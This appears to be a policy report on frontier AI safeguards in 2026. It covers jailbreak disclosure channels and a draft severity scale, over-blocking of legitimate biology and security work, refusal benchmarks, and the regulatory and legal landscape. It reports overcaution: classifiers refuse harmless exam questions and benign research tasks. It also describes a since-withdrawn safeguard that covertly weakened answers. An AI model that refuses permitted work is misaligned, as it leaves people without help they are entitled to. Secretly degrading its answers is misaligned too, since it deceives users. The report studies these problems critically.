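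Anthropic also made it easier to report jailbreaks. It opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began building a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) praises the new channel because anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic and warn other developers whose models have the same weakness, but Anthropic doesn't pay them for reports made through the channel.

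Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks still required a confidentiality agreement in August. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who work in AI safety research, conclude that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk. Their conclusion fits the timing, since the cyber channel opened just after the government took Anthropic's best models off the market over a cyber jailbreak.

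### How the severity scale works

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that developers had no shared standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, including the company whose report had led to the withdrawal.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

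- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 means expert-level results, or a large gain in speed for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
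- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets 0.

The first two axes describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon a jailbreak could become a practical problem. The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

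Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to block the technique, or if the technique became more dangerous when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off the model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, like those in many tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

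### Two invented jailbreaks

Two invented cases show how the arithmetic works. They assume that all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does.

| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | 4 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Result | CJS-0, because scoring stops at the first axis | 6 out of 16, which sets a provisional level that reviewers can raise |

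Jailbreak A is famous, easy to use and works on nearly everything, but it gives attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. Jailbreak B is secret and awkward to use, but it greatly helps experts with a narrow range of attacks. It makes sense for B to rank higher.

If a reviewer instead decides that A offers a slight capability gain and changes its first score from 0 to 1, its total becomes 13, more than twice B's. A is arguably more urgent, since anyone can use it today, but one point on one axis has moved it from the bottom of the scale to near the top. A's score therefore depends heavily on whether the reviewer thinks the capability gain is zero or merely small.

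That was the main disagreement in June. Anthropic said weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would make the capability gain 0 and the bypass CJS-0. An official who suspected the technique could find harder flaws might score the capability gain 1 or 2, and the other three scores would then count as well. The scale would have helped the two sides see exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have needed more tests to settle it.

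### What has become of the scale

CNAS had proposed a different set of four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three are similar to Anthropic's: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the method. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic's draft doesn't score this separately, although a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task is much more useful for a real attack.

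CNAS also wanted the government to assess reported jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each one, test it on other companies' models, and match the response to the risk, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. In June, Anthropic provided the comparison with other models after the withdrawal.

Resilient Cyber compared Anthropic's draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as an example to follow. Security teams have learned that a CVSS score alone is a poor guide to what to fix first, because it leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what the affected system does. Similarly, the same jailbreak could be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a disaster in a model that can change a company's live systems.

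The newsletter also questioned whether AI companies should own a scale that rates their own products. It suggested moving the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author helped found that project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but the companies do have a conflict of interest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but raise the same concern. Developers grade the jailbreaks that outsiders report, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to grade them low because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want independent experts to hear appeals and, eventually, an outside organisation to do the grading.

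In November, Ferreira reported the Frontier Model Forum's own proposal, whose criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The Forum's members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the idea has spread beyond the partners Anthropic named in June. It is still an industry proposal and doesn't bind the government that ordered the withdrawal.

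## What do the safeguards cost legitimate users?

Most people who use a model with safeguards rarely run into them. The safeguards mainly burden people whose ordinary work resembles misuse, especially biologists and security professionals, and people who can't join a programme that would loosen the restrictions.

### A low average can hide a blocked profession

In early data from Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026, at most 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and the rest ran entirely on Fable's own answers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

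*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small study, tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The older Opus 4.8 answered all of them, but Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, concentrated in certain subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
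| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after hard exercise. The sample is too small to show that the classifier blocks high-school biology questions more often than virology questions. If it blocked both at the same rate, a gap this large would still appear about 10% of the time. But chance can't explain the contrast with the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, none of which were blocked.

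An average over all sessions hides how heavily the safeguards affect a small group of users. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions, and 30 of them are biologists who get diverted in nine sessions out of ten. Then 270 of the 10,000 sessions are diverted, or 2.7%. The developer can truthfully say that 97% of sessions run normally even though the biologists can hardly use the model, and that figure will rise if they give up and leave.

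*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the API refused flagged requests outright unless the customer had turned on fallback to another model. One such refusal can stop an entire automated job. Claude Code did switch to Opus 4.8, but it recorded the switch in a separate log, so outside evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

### What the corrections changed

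The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported in August that over-blocking had become a running joke, with one observer saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". A rewrite of the biology rules that month cut fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic later described the figure more narrowly, as a drop in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, so the change did little for professional biologists.

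Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate for either version, so it is unclear whether more dangerous requests got through after the change. A better classifier can block fewer legitimate requests and also miss fewer dangerous ones. However, Anthropic's diagram of the change shows the boundary moving into the old safety margin, which should help jailbreaks that only slightly disguise a request. Anthropic could settle the question by running both versions on the same dangerous requests and publishing the share each one missed, without publishing the requests.

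In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives with Fable 5.1 and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. These are different measures, because interventions also fall when Anthropic allows more kinds of work. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 25 of them because someone was looking for vulnerabilities, and the new ones intervene 40 times. Allowing that work would account for 25 of the 60 fewer interventions, and greater precision for only the other 35. Fable 5.1's safeguards still intervene in exploit development, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. The last of these affects defenders who have to check software they bought without its source code.

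Anthropic said that neither its own tests nor outside tests had found a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. That is reassuring about the worst case, but it doesn't show how many less serious requests the looser rules mistakenly allow.

Programmers can also trigger a block without asking about security. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cyber checks on Claude Opus 5, released in July, cover files, search results, memory and connected tools as well as the user's message.

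Anthropic's own test scores give a rough idea of how much the safeguards still hinder legitimate users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Anthropic says interventions by the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results.

How much scientists lose in a fallback depends on how much better the first model is at their work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, so a biologist diverted from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August may have lost little. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on the same test. The test covers more than biology, but it suggests that falling back to Opus 5 became a much greater loss within a month.

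### Hidden limits on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage describing it from the model's 319-page system card. If a user asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or using a small set of extra trained parameters.

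Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The overall figure can understate the effect on those organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to about 30% of their requests.

Anthropic worried that recent models could speed up AI development. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it didn't want to help those most willing to break the ban. Secrecy would also have made the limit harder to get around, since a user who never sees a block doesn't know what to reword.

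When a safeguard covertly weakens an answer, the user can't tell it from an ordinary mistake. A researcher might abandon a good idea because the code Claude wrote for it didn't work. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported objections from people who usually disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the policy appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that someone using AI to study Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part.

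Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic had exempted itself. It could use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic would gain power over its rivals. Howard proposed in Fortune (2026) that the leading lab should stop using its top model for frontier work and that everyone else should have access to it. That would slow the leader, but a close rival could use the model to overtake it, so the frontier might advance anyway.

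Anthropic ended the secrecy on 10 June, the day after launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API users would get a reason for a refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, although Willison wanted it to drop the whole category. Users have good reason to want this safeguard to be visible, because it also protects Anthropic from competition. Outsiders can also check a visible safeguard for mistakes. The test with 120 exam questions worked only because every block produced an error that the testers could count.

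### Refusals of harmless work at several developers

Anthropic's classifiers refused only about 0.05% of Sonnet 4.5's traffic, but tests made up entirely of biology give very different figures. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks and changed only the protein. The benign version used a human protein with no biosecurity flag, while the dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. The difference between the two refusal rates, known as Youden's J, measures how well a model separates the groups:

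J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

| Model, May 2026 | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
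| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

Refusals of benign prompts more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra strictness gained nothing on this test. It may have made the model harder to jailbreak, which the test didn't measure. Grok 4.20 refused few benign prompts and all 15 prompts in a separate, plainly harmful set. That is a good result for direct requests, but FAR.AI later found that the model's successor, Grok 4.5, was cheap to jailbreak.

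A high J isn't always good either. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. A model that refuses it gets a better J, even though the user may be working on an antidote.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on longer tasks that involve working with data files. It includes 61 routine tasks from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data. One routine task was to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One hazardous task looked like an ordinary request to produce a protein, but the attached file contained a toxin's sequence.

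The 16 combinations of model and software refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Most refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%.

Biologists would probably see fewer refusals in daily work than in this test, because many of the routine tasks contained alarming words and the team had deliberately hidden the hazards. Both research teams also work at companies in the field, which have an interest in fewer refusals. Still, the Opus models were the strictest in this test, and Fable 5's blocked questions went to Opus 4.8 at launch, so some biologists may have had the same request refused twice. By August, blocked biology questions went to Opus 5, which has no biology fallback of its own.

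In cybersecurity, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. The three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more difficult to break into (system hardening) and none of the requests to analyse logs.

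The models refused students more often when they mentioned having authorisation (21.8% of requests) than when they didn't (11.6%). Harder requests may explain some of that gap, but when the researchers removed the mention from the refused prompts, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with misuse because attackers make them too. These models are too old to show how current ones behave, but anyone can still type "I'm authorised", whether or not it's true. Trusted access avoids this problem by checking the claim outside the conversation.

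NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports interviews in which experts suggested that safeguards often restrict beneficial uses of AI in biology. The scan doesn't estimate how much time or research is lost as a result.

### Who waits, and who is left out

Vetted programmes are meant to help these users, but they arrived later than the restrictions. Fable 5 launched on 9 June with professional biology blocked, and Anthropic announced the first participants in its life sciences programme 11 weeks later. In cyber, security teams outside Project Glasswing had to wait from April until October to apply for a Mythos model. By then an open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview in cyber, so attackers had an alternative while the restriction still held back defenders who followed the rules.

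Biologists who can't join are missing a useful tool. Anthropic had two outside organisations test proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to bind to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field.

Independent researchers and small laboratories have the most trouble getting access. OpenAI's biology programmes are for organisations, and applicants may have to promise internal controls that a two-person laboratory would struggle to set up. Anthropic's sign-up page for its cyber and life sciences programmes, *Claude Mythos access*, offers to tell people if their "organization may be eligible". NTI warns that specialised products are concentrating advanced biological AI in managed programmes for businesses.

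Discounts don't remove the safeguards' restrictions on legitimate researchers. In August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but only a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution could apply on behalf of a laboratory. Biologists and chemists who got a subscription were still limited to Opus models. Any researcher could apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but credits don't give access to blocked subjects.

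Access also depended on location. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the US government on wider access. A virologist at a public health laboratory in Kenya would have been unable to use it, even with better credentials than many American applicants.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues for independent audits and for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Anthropic has since set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits for open-source security, starting with a few large grants. The credits help with funding, but Anthropic still decides who gets them, and Schneier mainly objects to leaving such decisions to the company that built the model.

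### Why developers start narrow

Anthropic argues for starting with narrow access in biology because diverting a harmless question does much less damage than answering a dangerous one. A student whose question is diverted can use another model, but nobody can take back an answer that helped someone make a weapon. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give such a person significant uplift, and the company expected skilled attackers to disguise their work as research.

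The broad block also let everyone else use Fable 5 sooner. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, conceded at launch that the safeguards might block some harmless requests and said the company would improve them later. In cybersecurity, Anthropic wanted a small group of defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

These are good reasons for a temporary restriction, and Anthropic loosened the rules for everyday biology within two months. Professional biologists had to wait longer, partly because their requests are closer to the dangerous ones. But a developer also hears less from a small profession than from millions of people with questions about their lab results, and when the overall fallback rate is low, it can easily miss that the profession is still blocked.

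## Is the shared design a standard or an imitation?

The shared design is a common practice but hasn't become a standard. No law or industry body requires all four layers, and nobody has set a common level of attack that the layers must withstand. It is harder to say whether the design spread by imitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could have arrived at it separately because they face the same problem, but they also read each other's research, work with the same testers and answer to the same governments.

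### What a standard needs

A standard lets an outsider decide whether a product is good enough. A bicycle helmet, for example, must withstand an impact of a stated strength in a laboratory, and in many countries shops can't legally sell one that fails. Such a standard needs a written specification, a measurable pass mark, an independent check, a consequence for failure, and a way to revise the rules when products change.

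The closest thing to a specification is *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that in November proposed a way to rate jailbreaks. It catalogues refusal training, classifiers, user monitoring and tiered access, along with their known weaknesses. A new developer could learn from it what the layers are, but it describes what member companies use or are researching and leaves each company to choose which to adopt.

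There is no shared pass mark for these safeguards. FAR.AI and Anthropic count successful attacks differently, so the same safeguard could pass one test and fail the other. When Amodei wrote that Anthropic's classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models, he was applying the company's own standard.

A useful pass mark would need at least two numbers, one for attacks and one for harmless requests. A hypothetical pass mark for biology might require that ten experts find no universal jailbreak in 200 hours, and that the safeguards block no more than 1% of a fixed set of ordinary biology requests. At launch, Fable 5 might have met the first requirement but would certainly have failed the second.

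Independent checks exist, but developers mostly decide who makes them. AISI, CAISI, METR and SecureBio have all tested recent models, with different methods and levels of access. AISI reportedly didn't get to test the new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a severe consequence of a partial safeguard failure. However, the government never published the rule it had applied, so other developers couldn't tell how strong their own safeguards had to be.

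Developers constantly rewrite their own rules as they see fit. Under a real standard, testers, users and competitors would have a say in the changes, and a company struggling to meet a requirement couldn't weaken it alone.

### Four explanations for the same design

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike, and argued that this can happen even when it doesn't make them work better. Organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful. Professionals with similar training bring the same ideas to different employers. Governments, and other bodies that an organisation depends on, push it towards a particular form.

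Another, simpler explanation is that developers have the same problem and it has few good solutions. Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | When developers adopt the design | Evidence they have | Work they cite | How much the details differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem | When their own models become dangerous | Their own tests of each layer | Whatever helps solve the problem | A lot, where products differ |
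| Imitation under uncertainty | Soon after a prominent rival | Little at first | The rival's work | Very little, even in arbitrary choices |
| Shared professionals, testers and industry bodies | At about the same time, after shared discussions | Tests by the same outsiders | Common guidance and research | Little in terms and methods, more in products |
| Government pressure | After a law, an order or a threat | Whatever officials ask for | Laws and official guidance | Little within a country, more between countries |

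### Who adopted what, and when

In biology, Anthropic and OpenAI both turned on stricter safeguards when they could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous. This fits the idea that the same problem led both companies to the same design. But OpenAI launched its version only about two months after Anthropic, which had published its classifier research at the start of 2025. OpenAI could have borrowed from that research, although it probably couldn't have built a two-tier monitor and an enforcement system from scratch in two months.

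Anthropic and OpenAI had also been talking. Both were founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, so their staff could compare plans there before either company launched anything. The Forum's *Publications* lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a paper on biosafety thresholds from 12 May, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The Forum's catalogue of safeguards came out on 30 June, between the two launches.

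Later, each company moved first on some parts of the design, so any copying went in both directions. OpenAI let individuals verify themselves for cyber work in February 2026, months before Anthropic offered individuals anything similar on its strongest models. Anthropic described its probes in January 2026, before OpenAI first deployed its pause-and-check system, which also reads activations, with GPT-5.6.

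Google's timing fits every explanation. By October 2026 it had two rivals to copy, guidance from an industry group it had helped to found, and increasingly capable models of its own. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind had also signed an agreement with the US government to test its models, as had Microsoft and xAI.

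Governments can't have forced the first launches by law. California passed its AI safety law in September 2025, after both companies had acted, and the EU published its code of practice on 10 July, a week before OpenAI's launch and well after Anthropic's. But softer pressure had started by May 2024, when developers at a summit in Seoul promised governments they would publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. Those frameworks later triggered the stricter safeguards.

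Government pressure is much easier to see in cyber. Anthropic trained the stricter Fable 5 classifier while the model was offline on government orders, and it reviews applications for its highest cyber tier with officials. But Anthropic may also have helped shape government policy rather than simply yielding to pressure. It says it worked closely with the government for about ten weeks while officials developed the approach in the June executive order.

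### Evidence, citations and details

Anthropic and OpenAI tested refusal training and classifiers on their own models, and Anthropic redesigned its classifiers when red teamers found a weakness in them. A company that was only copying would have had little reason to do this. Neither company has published error rates for the other two layers, account monitoring and trusted access. Imitation would explain why these layers spread without proof that they work, but so would the difficulty of testing them. A developer can replay a jailbreak thousands of times, but would need a costly investigation to find out how many approved users are dishonest.

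Citations show that the companies' work was well known across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example of a trained classifier and refers to OpenAI's method for training safe completions. It also links to OpenAI's trusted access pilot for cyber, which had started eight days before the guidance was published. In this case at least, the guidance recorded what companies were already doing. Citing a rival doesn't prove imitation, though, because engineers seriously trying to solve a problem also read and cite each other.

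Amodei says that Anthropic wants other companies to copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and lets competition push others to follow. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

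Amodei's account is direct testimony that companies imitate each other, and that job candidates help to spread practices between them. But he has an interest in presenting his company as the one that others follow, and he doesn't name the practices in his example, so they may not include classifiers.

The best evidence against simple copying is that the safeguards differ in detail. OpenAI and Anthropic use different first checks and respond differently to a flagged answer. The thresholds differ too, even though a company could copy another's by changing a few words. According to the Forum's comparison, Amazon's cyber threshold is about helping a moderately skilled attacker, while Meta's thresholds describe outcomes, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams.

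But the Forum also found two ideas in most of the thresholds: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack without human help. Shared discussions would be a good explanation for why the thresholds have ideas in common but are worded differently.

Moonshot chose a different safeguard for Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing security material from the model's training. The same-problem explanation predicts this for an open-weight model. But Moonshot also works under a different government and in a different professional circle, so the case doesn't rule out the other explanations.

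FAR.AI's results fit poorly with the idea that facing the same problem is enough to lead companies to the same safeguards. Hosted models from four large companies differed enormously in how easily an attacker could get past their safeguards, and other developers already had a defence for every weakness FAR.AI found. Some companies had evidently neither developed these defences themselves nor copied them. Weaker models need less protection, which may explain part of the difference.

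The fact that developers face the same problem probably best explains why their safeguards share an outline, since a developer can act only on the model, the text, the account and the user's identity. Shared testers and industry discussions are a likely reason the terms and test methods are so similar. Government pressure clearly tightened cyber safeguards in 2026. Imitation is most plausible for the layers with the least evidence behind them.

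Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed, because there are only three developers and several causes acted in the same months. Dated internal design documents would help by showing what each company had planned before its rival's launch. Evidence from a developer outside this group that hosts a model of similar strength would also help. If that developer arrived at the same four layers without contact with the others, the common problem would be a much stronger explanation for the shared design.

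### Who could turn the practice into a standard?

Five sources of guidance or rules come closest, and none of them both requires the layers and sets a measurable level of robustness.

| Source | Does it require the four layers? | Does it name a level of robustness? | What happens if a company falls short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | No, it describes them | No | Nothing |
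| EU Code of Practice | No, it gives several as examples | Only in words: "sufficiently robust" | The company must hold back or withdraw the model; the European Commission can demand access or a recall |
| California's SB 53 | No, the company writes its own framework | No | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No; its threshold concerns what a model can do | The order sets no penalty |
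| Paris Call | No | No | Nothing |

#### Frontier Model Forum guidance

The Frontier Model Forum has the most relevant expertise. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that developers have committed to validate and share their safeguards against misuse. The Forum's cyber guidance covers all four layers but "does not prescribe an ideal combination". The Forum also acknowledges that terms such as "significant" uplift are ambiguous, so each company has to judge for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

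The Forum's caution is partly justified, because researchers still don't know how well many of the safeguards work. But its members would also have to meet any pass mark it set, which gives them a reason to keep the guidance vague. They could still publish a common test without a pass mark and let customers or governments decide what score they want.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice explains one way to meet them, but developers may show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later.

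The Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including jailbreaks. Its examples include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and access limited to vetted users. A company can use other safeguards if they suit the way it releases its model. It must also define measurable levels of risk and decide in advance which are acceptable, allowing for the chance that someone gets past the safeguards. The company therefore sets its own threshold for acceptable risk, but it has to justify that threshold to the EU's AI Office.

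The Code is strongest on independent checks. It requires qualified outside evaluators and suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none, or if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The second exception makes sense for a small update, but it could also cover many of the smaller models on which Anthropic found most of its misuse cases.

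#### California's SB 53

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its frontier models, follow it, and review it every year. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore comply by meeting a modest goal it set itself, but could be fined for missing an ambitious one.

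The law also leaves out some kinds of misuse. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, but a cyberattack must be the model's own conduct "with no meaningful human oversight", so an attack that a criminal directs step by step may fall outside the definition. Companies don't have to report a jailbreak alone, so the law wouldn't have required a report about the Fable 5 bypass. SB 53 also defines frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, so it wouldn't cover an equally dangerous model trained with less.

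SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the developers' own reasoning. It excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source isn't another general AI model. A company therefore can't use this exclusion by arguing that a rival's model would have revealed the same information, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. By contrast, the EU Code's rules on protecting a model's parameters from theft don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

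#### US testing under the executive order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order of 2 June, directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model gets special treatment. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to choose those partners. This gives trusted access an official role, but the order covers only cyber and does not require safeguards.

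The order also says that it doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so the order alone was a poor guide to what the government might do. When officials completed the testing framework in August, they kept it private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. Keeping a cyber test secret is reasonable if publishing it would help companies train for it or help attackers, but the government could still publish what developers must submit, how long a review takes, and how to appeal.

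Anthropic has promised designated officials early access to its safeguards as well as its most advanced models, which is more than the order asks for. It also wants a voluntary industry standard that later becomes regulation applying equally to every frontier developer. Government testers who saw several companies' safeguards could compare them using one method, which no company can do alone.

#### The Paris Call

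The French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists the signatories as six countries, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or xAI, and neither the United States nor China signed.

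The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing where appropriate and alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked means of enforcement. The alerts could still be valuable if a company used them to warn its rivals about a jailbreak that also worked on their models.

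### Common practice and the law

If someone used a model in a serious attack, a court might have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could point out that it had the same safeguards as other developers. Under American law, that would help its case but wouldn't settle it.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast sailed into a storm, and two barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led careful captains to seek shelter. Although only one tug company regularly supplied radios at the time, the court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

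Hand later reduced the idea to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution lowers the risk without eliminating it, the fair comparison is between its burden and the expected loss it prevents.

Suppose a classifier costs a company and its users $5 million a year, including the cost of wrongly blocked work, and cuts the yearly chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. The expected loss falls from $10 million a year to $2 million. A careful company would use the classifier, because it prevents $8 million of expected damage for $5 million. If both probabilities were ten times lower, it would prevent only $800,000 of expected damage and wouldn't be worth its cost.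 Nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that precisely, so each side's experts could produce a calculation in its favour.

The formula still helps when a precaution imposes little burden. Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers added only about 1% to computing costs and refused very few ordinary requests. A developer of a dangerous model would have trouble arguing that such a system was too burdensome, even if most of its competitors had nothing similar. Fable 5's original biology block was much more burdensome because it stopped so much legitimate research, and a rival could reasonably have chosen something narrower.

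A victim would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that better safeguards would have prevented the harm. The developer could reply that a determined criminal, who is most directly to blame, would have used an open-weight model instead. How many months open-weight models lag behind could therefore matter in court as well as in security planning.

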